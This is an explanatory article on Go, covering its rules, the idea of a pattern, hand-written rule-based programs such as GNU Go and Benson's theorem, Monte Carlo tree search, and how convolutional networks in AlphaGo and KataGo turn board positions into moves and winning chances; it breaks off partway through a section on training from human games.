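# How Go-playing neural networks recognise patterns without explicit symbols, and whether they understand them

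## Go, patterns, and two ways of representing them

Go is a two-player board game, invented in China more than 2,500 years ago, in which each player tries to surround more of the board than the other. The rules fit on a page, but for decades computers played it badly, and many researchers thought strong play needed a kind of judgement that nobody knew how to program. Then, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo and its successors, including the open-source program KataGo, play better than any human. They rely on artificial neural networks, which are large collections of numbers that a training procedure adjusts, and nobody wrote the patterns of good play into those numbers.

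One question is how a network extracts patterns from games. Another, on which philosophers disagree, is whether having the patterns amounts to understanding them. In an older tradition in artificial intelligence, people write down symbols and rules for a program to follow, so a third question is what it means for those systems if one without such rules plays best. Understanding these questions requires a little knowledge of Go and a definition of "pattern" that does not settle the answers in advance.

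### The rules of the game

The standard board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines with 361 intersections, called points. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point, starting with Black, and stones never move once placed. Players name a point by its column letter and row number, starting from A1 in the lower left corner and skipping the letter I.

An empty point next to a stone, along a line and not diagonally, is a liberty of that stone. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, a stone on the side has three and a stone in the corner only two. Stones of one colour on adjacent points form a group and share their liberties. White stones at C3 and D3, for example, make one group with six liberties, while white stones at C3 and D4 touch only diagonally and make two separate groups. (The British Go Association's *How to Play* keeps the word "string" for this strict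 sense and also uses "group" for several strings close together. Many players do the same.)

When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board. For example, a white stone at C3 with black stones at B3, C2 and C4 has one liberty left, at D3, and Black can capture it by playing there. Most rule sets forbid players to fill the last liberty of their own group unless the move captures something, which opens up a liberty again.

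That restriction makes some groups impossible to capture, although this isn't written in the rules. Suppose Black has stones at A2, B2, C2, D2, B1 and D1, and White occupies every point around the outside. The only liberties left are A1 and C1. White would have to fill both to capture the group, but the first stone would have no liberties and capture nothing, so White may not play it. A1 and C1 are eyes, and a group with two secure eyes is alive for the rest of the game. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes and living enemy stones surround it. Players usually leave a dead group where it is and remove it when the game ends. An exception is seki, a local stand-off in which neither of two opposing groups has two eyes, but neither side can attack without losing its own stones first.

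If the black stone at B1 is removed, the group encloses three empty points in a row, and its survival depends on whose turn it is. Black can play B1 to restore the two eyes, but if White plays there first, Black can no longer make two eyes and the group will die. The British Go Association teaches beginners a similar position because it comes up so often. However many stones the surrounding group has, one stone in the middle decides whether it lives. Calling a group "alive" is therefore a claim about what will happen if both sides play well from here on, not a description of something visible like the stones' colour. Counting eyes is a way to reach that claim without playing the moves out.

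A distant stone can decide whether a group is captured. With a black stone at D4 and white stones at C4, D3, D5 and E3, Black has one liberty, at E4. If Black extends there, the two black stones have liberties at F4 and E5, and White takes F4. Black extends to E5 and White plays E6; Black extends to F5 and White plays G5. This sequence, called a ladder, can last for fifty moves or more. It zigzags towards the opposite corner, leaving Black with a single liberty after every white move, until the black stones reach the edge and White captures them all. But if a black stone already stands at K10, the centre of the board, six columns and six rows from D4, the black stones connect to it, gain extra liberties and escape, and White is left with a long trail of weak stones to defend.

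One more rule prevents endless repetition. Suppose Black has stones at A3, B2, B4 and C3, and White has stones at C2, C4 and D3. White plays B3 and captures the stone at C3. The new white stone now has only one liberty, at C3, so Black could retake at once and restore the earlier position, and the players could repeat these captures forever. Players call this a ko. The ko rule requires Black to play elsewhere before retaking, and Black will usually make a threat that White has to answer. The outcome of a local fight can therefore depend on how many threats each player can make elsewhere on the board.

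The game ends when both players pass in succession. A player's territory is the empty points their stones surround, such as the eyes at A1 and C1. The British Go Association teaches a scoring method in which each player adds up their territory and the stones they have captured. In its sample game on a 9 by 9 board, Black has 15 points of territory and one captured stone, and White has 17 points of territory, so White wins by one. Under Chinese rules, players add up their territory and their own stones on the board, which nearly always produces the same winner. White also receives about seven extra points as compensation for moving second.

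### Why nobody can list every case

A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves, and a typical game lasts about 150 moves. For chess, the figures are about 35 and 80. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, uses these numbers to explain why exhaustive search is infeasible. They imply roughly $250^{150}$, or $10^{360}$, possible sequences of moves in Go, compared with about $10^{123}$ in chess.

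There are fewer positions than sequences. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so the board has $3^{361}$ possible colourings. A colouring is a legal position only if every group has at least one liberty. For a 2 by 2 board, *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) reports that 57 of the 81 colourings are legal. For the full board, *The Number of Legal Go Positions* (Tromp, 2016) gives an exact count, a 171-digit number beginning with 208, or about 1.2% of all colourings.

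Counting the roughly $10^{170}$ legal Go positions took more than 250,000 processor-hours, which is far too little time to visit each one. The program instead fills the board point by point and records only the frontier between the filled and unfilled parts: the colours of the stones there, which of them still need a liberty, and how those are connected. Two partly filled boards with the same frontier can be completed in exactly the same ways, however different they look further back, so the program treats them as one case and has to track only a few hundred billion kinds of frontier.

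Counting positions is much easier than judging them. Tromp and Farnebäck cite a 1983 proof that Go with the basic ko rule, generalised to boards of any size, is EXPTIME-complete. This means no method can work out the winner from every position in time that grows only as a fixed power of the board's size. Even ladders belong to a class of very hard problems in their most tangled forms. Ladders in real games are mostly easier, because nearly every move is forced.

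Positions that look alike often have the same outcome. If they always did, the size of the game would matter less, because a program could store a sample of positions and go by the nearest match. But a single stone on a board of 361 points can reverse the outcome, as the stone at B1 does for the corner group and the stone at K10 does for the ladder. A useful shortcut has to ignore most differences between positions and still respond to the few that change the outcome.

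### What a pattern is

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defines such a shortcut precisely. The paper is about whether beliefs exist, but its argument begins with a picture made of 900 black and white dots. A list of every dot, which Dennett calls the bit map, takes 900 bits to transmit. If the dots form regular bars, a shorter message can state the rule (ten black, ten white, and so on) and then list the stray dots that break it. More printing errors make the list of exceptions longer. Once the message is as long as the bit map, there is no pattern left to describe.

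This builds on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, in which a series is random if nothing shorter than the series itself can reproduce it. Dennett reverses the definition to say that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If we extend this to prediction, a pattern is a regularity that lets someone describe or predict a thing more briefly than by listing every case.

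Dennett argues that giving each picture a name and sending only the name saves nothing, because a scheme with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots needs names up to 900 bits long. The equivalent in Go, a table that pairs every legal position with its correct verdict, would support perfect play without containing a single pattern in compressed form. The rule "a group with two secure eyes is alive" replaces an astronomical number of the table's entries with one line.

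On this account, a description of a pattern need not be exact. Dennett observes that for many purposes it is enough to know that a picture shows bars with 25% noise, without knowing which dots are wrong. Similarly, a method of judging Go positions can capture a pattern while getting some positions wrong. Those errors may still matter a lot in a game where an opponent can look for them.

The definition also allows the description to take any form. If the same 900 bits were rewritten as hexadecimal digits, they would look like noise to a human reader, even though the bars would still be there. Whether a person sees a pattern also depends on training. Expert chess players can accurately recall a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random, whereas novices find both boards equally hard. A description of a pattern in Go may therefore be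 a sentence, a piece of program code, or a mass of numbers that no person can read. It passes Dennett's test if it is shorter than the table. This test is fairly undemanding, and passing it doesn't settle whether the person or system holding the description understands anything.

### "This group is alive", as a rule and as numbers

A symbolic representation expresses knowledge as discrete, named items and explicit rules that a program manipulates. To judge the corner group this way, a program might start from the stone at A2 and collect every black stone connected to it into an item called a group. The program then finds the empty points that the group encloses, joins adjacent ones into a single space, and labels each separate space an eye. If the group has at least two eyes, the program applies a rule that labels it "alive".

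Each step has a meaning that a Go player would recognise, and if the verdict is wrong, a programmer can find the faulty line. In *Playing for More than the Win*, a review of game-playing programs, Epstein (2022) treats this transparency to designers as the defining advantage of symbolic representation. The drawback appears once B1 is empty. The program now finds one enclosed space of three points and no pair of eyes, so it needs another rule that three points in a row are unsettled and the middle one is decisive. Four enclosed points need more rules: away from the corners, a straight line of four is alive, a two-by-two square is dead, and the status of a T-shape depends on who moves first. Seki and ko require further rules.

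Some of what players know is hard to define with explicit rules. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, wrote rules to detect eyes, ladders, cuts and walls on the board, defining a wall as four stones of one colour in a row. They acknowledge that such definitions may not exactly match players' intuitions. They did not try to write rules for "influence" or "sente" (roughly, holding the tempo of the game), although players use both words often and effectively.

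The alternative is to let a program derive its own regularities from examples. *AI and Play, Part 2* (Hsu, 2020), a history written for the Computer History Museum, treats Go as the case that showed how much this approach could achieve. The usual tool is a neural network, a long calculation built from very simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The units form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so later layers can build on combinations that earlier ones have computed. One could even choose the weights by hand to make a unit that detects a small black eye. For a given point, the unit would add one for each neighbouring black stone and one for each side where the board ends, then subtract three, and subtract one more if the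 point itself is occupied. At A1 in the finished corner group the total is one, but without the stone at B1 it would be zero.

In practice nobody chooses the weights. They start as small random numbers, and the network's first outputs are worthless. Training consists of showing it an example with a known answer, measuring the error, and changing every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The direction comes from calculus: the gradient is the list of numbers that tells how much the output would change for a tiny change in each weight. For the part of AlphaGo that predicts who will win, Silver and colleagues give the rule

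$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial v_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\,\bigl(z - v_\theta(s)\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $v_\theta(s)$ is the prediction for position $s$, and $z$ is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network outputs 0.2 for a game that the player went on to win, the error is 0.8. Weights that would raise the prediction if they were larger go up a little, and weights that would lower it go down. Then comes the next example, and the procedure repeats over millions of positions.

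Training produces a learned representation, which is the set of numbers that the trained network computes from its input, without a programmer defining what they represent. As Epstein notes, a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so nothing in principle prevents a network from judging life and death correctly. That theorem does not guarantee that training will find suitable weights, or determine what the learned representation will look like if it does.

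The corner group enters the network as a grid of numbers that mark where the stones are. Each layer turns these into other numbers, and the last gives an estimate of Black's chance of winning, which should fall sharply if White gets to play at B1. For the estimate to be right, the calculation must somehow depend on whether Black can make two eyes. But the training rule acts only on the error in the final prediction and has no term for eyes, so the network doesn't have to develop a single unit that stands for "eye", like the hand-made detector. It might, but the information could instead be spread over hundreds of units, each of which also responds to the edge of the board, nearby white stones, or some feature for which players have no word. The only way to find out is to examine a trained network.

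## Go programs built from hand-written rules and patterns

For nearly forty years, most people who wrote Go programs tried to put their own knowledge of the game into code. Albert Zobrist wrote the first such program in 1968, as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. It introduced an influence function, which roughly estimates who controls each part of the board. Black stones start with a large positive number, white stones with a large negative one, and empty points with zero. The program then repeats one step a few times. Every point with a positive number adds one to each of its neighbours, and every point with a negative number subtracts one from each of its neighbours. Around a lone black stone, two repetitions leave a 2 on the adjacent and diagonal points and a 1 on the points two steps away in a straight line. Areas where the numbers end up positive count as Black's.

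This map captures some of what players mean by "influence", a word that Tomlin and colleagues did not try to define by rule. But the calculation gives dead stones as much influence as living ones, so the map can be badly wrong until something else has determined which stones will survive.

In the 1970s the psychologist Walter Reitman and the programmer Bruce Wilcox tried to reproduce in a program how a Go player organises the board. *Perception and Representation of Spatial Relations in a Program for Playing Go* (1975) describes their approach. The program grouped stones into larger named objects with links between them, and chose moves by reasoning about those objects. Most strong programs of the next three decades worked in a similar way.

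### One pattern taken apart

By the 1990s the leading programs combined a library of hand-written patterns with a search that worked out local captures. David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go was one of the best known, but it was a commercial product. GNU Go, which remained competitive until 2008, is free software, and its manual explains the patterns in detail. GNU Go's *The Pattern Code* uses this one as a teaching example:

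```
?O.
.X*
?O.
```

The diagram is the template. O is a friendly stone, X is an enemy stone and a dot is an empty point. A question mark is any point on the board, empty or occupied, and the star marks the proposed move. Here an enemy stone stands between two friendly ones, and the proposed move blocks it on the right. The program searches the whole board for this arrangement, including its rotations and reflections.

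Stones outside the diagram can spoil the move, so the pattern also has a constraint, which the program checks by trying out hypothetical moves. It plays a friendly stone at the star and lets the enemy stone extend to the left. If the friendly side can now capture the enemy stones, the program accepts the pattern. Otherwise it plays another friendly stone at the upper right, which joins the star to the upper stone, and checks whether an enemy stone cutting at the lower right would be captured at once. If so, the two friendly stones are effectively connected and the program accepts the pattern. If not, it rejects the pattern.

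The last part is the action. For a connecting pattern, GNU Go records that the move joins two "dragons", its term for sets of groups that it treats as connected. For other patterns, it records different reasons for a move, such as securing territory or attacking a weak dragon. A few patterns forbid a move even if other patterns support it. The program then converts the reasons for each move into a value and picks the move with the highest value.

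Many constraints depend on whether a particular group can be captured. The program determines this by search, as GNU Go's *Tactical reading* explains. One procedure looks for a capturing move and another for a defence, and they call each other in turn. The attack succeeds when the group comes off the board, and the defence succeeds when the group has enough liberties. Five liberties are always enough, and beyond a default depth of 16 moves, three are enough. The program can still follow a ladder with this lower limit, because the fleeing stones never get a third liberty unless they escape. According to the manual, "captured" is usually right, but "defended" may only mean that the search stopped too early, and such a group often has no way to make two eyes.

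### Benson's theorem

The best example of hand-written Go knowledge is a theorem that David Benson published in 1976 in *Life in the Game of Go*. It concerns unconditionally alive groups. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines these as groups that the opponent cannot capture even with unlimited consecutive moves.

Working this out one group at a time is impossible, because the definition of life is circular. A group is alive if it has two living eyes, and an eye is living if only living groups surround it. *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) gives an example in which several groups depend on one another in this way and a program can only judge them together. Benson's procedure does so by provisionally accepting every group and then eliminating the ones that fail. For Black, it goes as follows:

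1. List all black groups, and all the regions that black stones enclose. A region may contain white stones. It is "vital" to a group if every empty point in it is a liberty of that group.
2. Delete every group that has fewer than two vital regions left on the list.
3. Delete every region that has a deleted group on its border.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing more changes.

By the theorem, the groups left at the end are exactly the unconditionally alive ones. To see why White can't capture any of them, suppose Black always passes and White is about to capture the first one. The group has two vital regions, and White can fill only one point per turn, so White must have filled one region completely while the other still had an empty point. But White's last move in the filled region would have been illegal, for the same reason that White may not play at A1 in the previous section's corner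 group.

That corner group passes the test. Without the stone at B1, it has only one enclosed region and rightly fails. A Black group whose only eye space is a straight line of four points in the middle of the board also fails, even though it is alive in any normal game. If White plays on one of the two middle points, Black plays on the other and has two eyes. The group fails because Benson's test only passes groups that would survive even if Black never answered White's moves.

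Players rely on such answers all the time. An extra move to finish off two eyes is a wasted turn if the group can already meet every threat, so good players leave it out. Niu and Müller (2004), in *An Improved Safety Solver for Computer Go*, measured the effect on final positions. Benson's test proved only 16.9% of the points safe in 31 positions from games between amateurs, and 13.6% in 27 positions from the games of a top professional. These games were already over, so the test would probably do even worse in the middle of a game.

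Niu and Müller's own program searched for the defender's answers to each attack. Given up to 200 seconds for each region, it proved about half the points safe, but most areas with more than 18 empty points were still too large for it. Müller had already concluded in *Playing it Safe* (1997) that in general a program cannot establish safety by applying rules to a still position and has to search. Any test for two eyes also misses some safe stones. *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database* (2024) points out that a group in seki is safe too.

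The theorem also covers only the stones and does not guarantee the territory around them. To keep that territory, the owner may have to capture intruders. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, show that the necessary capture may be illegal under rules that forbid recreating any earlier position of the whole board. They had to replace "vital" with a stricter condition, which requires every point of the region, including those under enemy stones, to touch the group.

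Programs can still use the theorem. GNU Go contains an equivalent test, as Gunnar Farnebäck (2004), one of its developers, confirmed on the project's mailing list. Shih and colleagues used unconditional life as the goal of a search guided by a neural network, and solved 68 of 106 problems from a professional's book, compared with 11 for an earlier solver. The theorem is well suited to recognising that a fight is over, but offers little help with choosing a move during it.

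### Why the approach stalled

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the principles of Go were more mysterious than those of chess and depended more on judgement. Programmers who interviewed strong players, or were strong players themselves, constantly faced this problem. An expert could point to the right move and often give a reason for it, but seldom said when that reason would not apply, so the programmer had to discover the exceptions from lost games.

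Two of GNU Go's connection patterns match places where the enemy cannot safely cut, so the program can treat the stones on either side as one dragon. But in some positions a pattern matches at two places at once, and the enemy can push in and break one of the connections. The developers therefore wrote another pattern, CB11, which detects this situation and stops the others from matching. Elsewhere they added an instruction for cases where the program would wrongly assume that capturing a stone produces an eye. Each correction is sensible, but it has to work alongside all the existing patterns. By about 2001, a competitive program could contain 50 to 100 modules for different aspects of the game.

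Beginners learn never to fill their own eyes, and many programs skip such moves to save time, but even this safe-looking rule has exceptions. Kharma and Schintke's solver also skips these moves, but on a board with a single row of 12 points, it could not prove Black's win until they turned the shortcut off. In the winning line, Black fills an eye and immediately loses three stones, which changes the positions that can legally recur later.

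I think the deepest difficulty was evaluating the whole board.

In chess, adding up the pieces gives a usable estimate of who is ahead. In Go, the estimate depends on which groups will live. If a program counts a dead group of 20 stones as alive, it misses 20 captured stones and the 20 points of territory underneath them, an error of 40 points in a game that a single point can decide. The status of one group often depends on its neighbours, so one mistake can lead to others. Faster computers barely helped, because searching further ahead with an unreliable evaluation mostly finds positions that the program misjudges.

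These programs played poorly. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards. Each rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. A 1983 article estimated that programs were at best 20 kyu, the level of a novice. In 1997 the program Handtalk won a prize by beating three players aged 11 to 13, ranked between 2 and 6 dan, who gave it 11 handicap stones. Yet in 1998 very strong players could give programs 25 to 30 stones and still win, partly because people who knew a program's weaknesses could steer the game towards them.

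### Letting game records set the weights

A program can choose between conflicting patterns by measuring how often experts play them. David Stern, Ralf Herbrich and Thore Graepel did this in *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go* (2006). Their program collected the arrangements of stones around each move in 181,000 expert games and learned a value for each arrangement. In new positions, its top-ranked move matched the professional's 34% of the time.

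Rémi Coulom's *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007) treats each choice of move as a contest. A candidate move has several features, such as capturing a stone, lying close to the previous move, or matching a certain local shape. Each feature $i$ has a strength $\gamma_i$, and the probability of move $m$ is

$$P(m) = \frac{\prod_{i \in m} \gamma_i}{\sum_{k} \prod_{i \in k} \gamma_i},$$

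where the sum runs over all legal moves $k$. Suppose only three moves are legal. If the first has two features with strengths 4 and 3, its total is 12, and if the other two have totals of 6 and 2, the first gets a probability of 12/20, or 60%. Training adjusts the strengths until the moves that experts chose become as probable as possible. With just 652 games, Coulom's method predicted 34.9% of expert moves.

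A person still had to choose the features, but no longer had to decide how much each one mattered or which took priority when they conflicted. But the method assumes that features contribute independently, so it cannot learn that a shape is good only in combination with something else unless a programmer adds that combination as a feature.

### Random games instead of an evaluation

The other change was in how programs evaluated positions. A finished game is easy to score, so a program can judge an unfinished position by playing it out to the end many times with random moves and counting how often each side wins. These random games, called playouts, need almost no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. The main extra rule bans players from filling their own eyes, because otherwise they would keep killing their own groups and the games would hardly ever end.

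Plain averaging can overrate a move that has only one good reply. Suppose a move loses to one reply out of 20 and wins against the others. A random opponent finds that reply only 5% of the time, so the move appears to win 95% of its games. In 2006 Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which addresses this by storing results for each move and reply in a growing tree. The program tries replies more often if they have done well for the opponent, so the one good reply soon gets most of the playouts and the estimate for the original move falls.

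The program also has to keep trying moves that have done badly so far, in case they were unlucky. A rule that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the same year picks the move with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the move's share of wins, $n_i$ the number of times the program has tried it, $N$ the total number of tries, and $c$ a constant that sets how much to explore. With $c = 1$ and 100 tries in total, a move that has won 55% of 90 tries scores about 0.78, while one that has won 50% of 10 tries scores about 1.18. The program tries the less explored move next. Programs with neural networks use a different formula, which also takes account of the network's opinion of each move.

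Unlike the older programs, these became clearly stronger with more computing time. Coulom's program Crazy Stone used the learned patterns to make its playouts less random and to decide which moves to search first. The Many Faces of Go added tree search to its existing knowledge and won the 2008 Computer Olympiad. The programs still handled long forced sequences badly, because a playout that has to find many correct moves in a row will usually get at least one wrong.

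By 2009 such programs held low dan ranks on an internet Go server. In 2012 the program Zen, with a four-stone handicap, beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional of the highest rank, 9 dan, by 20 points. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat another 9-dan professional, Yoshio Ishida, with the same handicap. Without a handicap, the best programs were still weaker than the strongest amateurs. In 2014 Crazy Stone played an even best-of-five match against Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur 6 dan. It won the first game by a point and a half but lost the match.

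## How a network turns a board position into a move and a winning chance

A neural network starts from the stones and computes its own intermediate features, whereas Coulom's method weighed features that a person had chosen. In the first example of a capture, black stones at B3, C2 and C4 leave a white stone at C3 with one liberty, at D3. If it is Black's turn and nothing elsewhere is more urgent, a good network should give D3 a high probability, and its estimate of Black's winning chance should reflect the coming capture.

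### What goes in

The position enters the network as a stack of 19 by 19 grids, called planes. One plane has a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone and a 0 everywhere else, and another does the same for the opponent. Labelling stones as "own" and "opponent" instead of black and white lets the network use the same weights for both players.

AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, received 48 planes, according to *CH-Go* (2023). Some held only the stones and how recently each was played. Many others held the results of calculations that programmers had written, such as the number of liberties of each group, how many stones a move would capture, and whether it would win or escape a ladder. One plane marked the legal moves that don't fill the player's own eyes. In the example position, AlphaGo's input would therefore already record that the stone at C3 has one liberty and that a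 move at D3 captures one stone.

Programmers usually give each liberty count its own on/off plane. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses eight, with the last for eight or more liberties. Losing a liberty usually matters far more when a group has two than when it has eight, and separate planes let the first layer give each count its own weight.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, dropped the hand-coded features. Its input had 17 planes, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026): eight for the player's own stones in the current and seven previous positions, eight for the opponent's, and one for the side to move. The history matters because the ko rule can forbid a move for reasons the current board doesn't show. The program in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) uses only two grids. One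 holds −1 for a black stone, 1 for a white stone and 0.5 for a point that the ko rule forbids, and the other shows whose turn it is.

KataGo's input lies between these extremes. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) lists 18 planes, plus ten numbers for facts about the whole game, such as the rules and White's compensation. The planes mark stones with one, two or three liberties, the last five moves, stones that a ladder can capture, and moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. Two planes mark areas that a version of Benson's 1976 algorithm proves safe. KataGo's developers have since revised the list. The small network *vibego b7c106nbt*, which its developer trained to imitate a KataGo network, takes 14 planes from the seventh version of the list.

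Wu tested the Go-specific features by training a version without them. That version, which also lacked two minor shortcuts for ending games, needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. AlphaGo Zero had already become superhuman without such features, so the features seem to speed up learning more than they provide anything a network could not learn.

### One filter, worked by hand

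The first layer moves a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the board. At each point it multiplies each weight by the input number underneath, adds up the products over all planes, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative total with zero. For a 3×3 filter, the output at row $r$ and column $c$ is

$$y(r,c)=\max\Bigl(0,\;b+\sum_{m}\sum_{i=-1}^{1}\sum_{j=-1}^{1}w_m(i,j)\,x_m(r+i,c+j)\Bigr),$$

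where $x_m$ is plane $m$, $w_m$ holds the filter's weights for that plane, and $b$ is the bias. This operation is a convolution, and a network built from such layers is a convolutional network. Each filter produces a new board-sized grid of numbers, called a channel.

Suppose we want a filter that detects a lone enemy stone with one liberty left. Only the planes for the opponent's stones and for empty points are needed, with these weights and a bias of zero:

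$$w_{\text{opponent}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2&0\\-2&2&-2\\0&-2&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad w_{\text{empty}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\-1&0&-1\\0&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Around C3, the two planes contain

$$x_{\text{opponent}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad x_{\text{empty}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&0&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The white stone in the middle contributes 2, the empty point at D3 contributes −1, and the four empty diagonal points contribute nothing, so the output is 1. Without the black stone at C4, the white stone would have two liberties and the output would be 2 − 2 = 0. At a point with no white stone, the total is never positive. The filter also works at the edge of the board, because points off the board count as zero in both planes.

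The −2 weights switch the filter off when the white stone has a white neighbour. Some of the two stones' shared liberties lie outside the 3×3 window, so a single filter of this size can't count them. This filter therefore misses every group of two or more stones that is about to be captured, and detecting those groups takes more layers.

A filter resembles one of GNU Go's templates, except that GNU Go tried every rotation and reflection automatically. The filter above is symmetrical, but an ordinary convolutional network has to learn each orientation of an asymmetrical shape separately. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* compensates by running the network on all eight rotations and reflections of the board and combining the results.

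A real network has far too many weights for a person to choose one at a time. The final network in Wu's main experiment had 256 channels per layer, so a single 3×3 layer contained 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights.

Weights can still be designed deliberately if a program writes them. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Anthropic's language model Claude wrote code that set all 1,480,274 weights of a network for 9 by 9 Go, without training the network or running it on a board. This network won about 85% of its games against a trained network of the same size, although that opponent had learned from only about 700,000 games. So a designer who knows what to write can put explicit Go logic into a network's weights without training it.

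### From small patterns to the whole board

The second layer applies its filters to the first layer's channels. Suppose one first-layer channel marks lone white stones with a single liberty, as above, and another copies the plane of empty points. A second-layer filter could add 1 for each marked stone next to a point, add 1 if the point is empty, and then subtract 1. At D3 the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. At B3, which is next to the white stone but occupied, it is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and at an empty point far away it is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. After two layers, one channel marks D3 as a capturing move. Later layers could combine this with information about whether the capture saves a black group.

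Each 3×3 layer carries information one point further in every direction, including diagonally. After $n$ such layers, the number at a point can depend only on the square of $2n+1$ by $2n+1$ points centred there, which researchers call its receptive field. In the earlier ladder example, the black stone at K10 is six columns and six rows from D4, so it cannot affect the numbers at D4 before the sixth layer.

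AlphaGo's policy network had a 5×5 layer followed by eleven 3×3 layers and a final layer that processed each point separately. Its receptive field therefore extended 13 points in each direction, but the opposite edges of the board are 18 steps apart. The hand-coded ladder planes supplied some of the missing long-range information, because the program calculated them by following each ladder to its end.

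Small networks today can have the same limit. KataGo's *Extra Networks* offers a compact network but warns that its six blocks of layers are too few to combine information from the whole board at once. The network may therefore play unusually badly around very large groups and in capturing races, where each player tries to be first to fill the liberties of the other's group.

A large receptive field may still not be enough to count a long group's liberties, because the network has to work out which stones belong to the group. If it does this by passing information from each stone to the next, the number of layers it needs depends on the length of the chain, which can wind back and forth across the board.

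Adding layers creates a training problem. The correction for each weight depends on a gradient that training calculates backwards from the output, and every layer multiplies it by some factor. If that factor were 0.8, the gradient would shrink to about 0.00000002 of its size after 79 layers, and the first layers would hardly learn. The standard remedy is the residual block, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes as

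$$\mathbf{x}\;\longmapsto\;\mathbf{x}+g(\mathbf{x}).$$

The block adds the result of a calculation, $g$, to its input $\mathbf{x}$ instead of replacing the input. In Wu's network, $g$ consists of two rounds of the same three steps: rescale the numbers to a convenient range, replace negative ones with zero, and apply a 3×3 convolution. For a single number, the block's derivative is $1+g'(x)$, and the 1 lets part of the gradient pass back through the block without shrinking. If changing the input wouldn't help, the block can leave it almost unchanged, so later blocks can still receive the positions of the stones.

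AlphaGo Zero used one convolutional layer followed by 19 or 39 residual blocks. Each block had two convolutional layers, so the larger version had 79 convolutional layers before its outputs.

KataGo also uses global pooling to carry information directly across the board. At a few places in the network, it calculates the average and maximum of some channels over all the points, then uses these figures to raise or lower other channels everywhere. This suits ko fights, where distant threats matter. Without global pooling, training took about 1.6 times as long to reach the same strength.

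However, pooling passes on only an average or maximum, which can indicate that a ko threat exists but not where it is.

### What comes out

AlphaGo used separate networks to propose moves and to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero and KataGo use a single trunk of shared layers with two sets of output layers, called the policy head and the value head.

The policy head calculates one score for each of the 361 points. Passing is also a legal move but has no place on the board, so KataGo calculates its score from numbers pooled over all the points. A function called softmax turns the 362 scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

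$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{362}e^{z_j}}.$$

Illegal moves get a probability of zero. If only three moves were legal, and D3 scored 4 while the others scored 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%.

Coulom's formula is a special case of softmax. If each feature's strength is $\gamma=e^{w}$, multiplying the strengths is the same as adding the $w$'s, so a move's score is a sum of separate contributions. AlphaGo kept a model of this kind for its playouts because it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the policy network took 3 milliseconds. Silver and colleagues report that the faster model predicted 24.2% of expert moves. The policy network ends with the same softmax, but its scores can depend on combinations of features that nobody has listed.

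AlphaGo's value network ends with a single number,

$$v=\tanh\Bigl(b+\sum_i w_i h_i\Bigr),$$

where the $h_i$ are the outputs of the layer before. The function tanh squeezes any total into the range from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win, and $(1+v)/2$ converts the result into a winning chance. An output of 0.2 therefore means 60%. KataGo instead applies softmax to three scores, for a win, a loss and no result, because under some rules a repeating position can leave a game without a winner.

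KataGo also predicts the final score and who will own each point at the end of the game. The ownership figures run from −1 for the opponent to 1 for the player to move, so the figure for C3 should be close to 1 if Black will capture the stone there. Wu argues that these outputs improve training because they locate mistakes. If a network misjudges one corner and loses, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible, but the ownership error is concentrated in that corner. Without the ownership and score predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

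The ownership map is the part of KataGo's output closest to a label of "alive" or "dead". If it assigns the points under a white group to Black, the network in effect predicts that the group will die. But the network makes a separate prediction for each point, and the output format doesn't guarantee that connected stones get the same prediction, even though they must live or die together.

### Training on human moves

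Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's policy network to imitate people. They took about 30 million positions from games on the KGS Go server, along with the move that a strong amateur had made in each. The training rule changes the weights $\sigma$ to make the human move $a$ in position $s$ more probable:

$$\Delta\sigma\propto\frac{\partial\log p_\sigma(a\mid s)}{\partial\sigma}.$$

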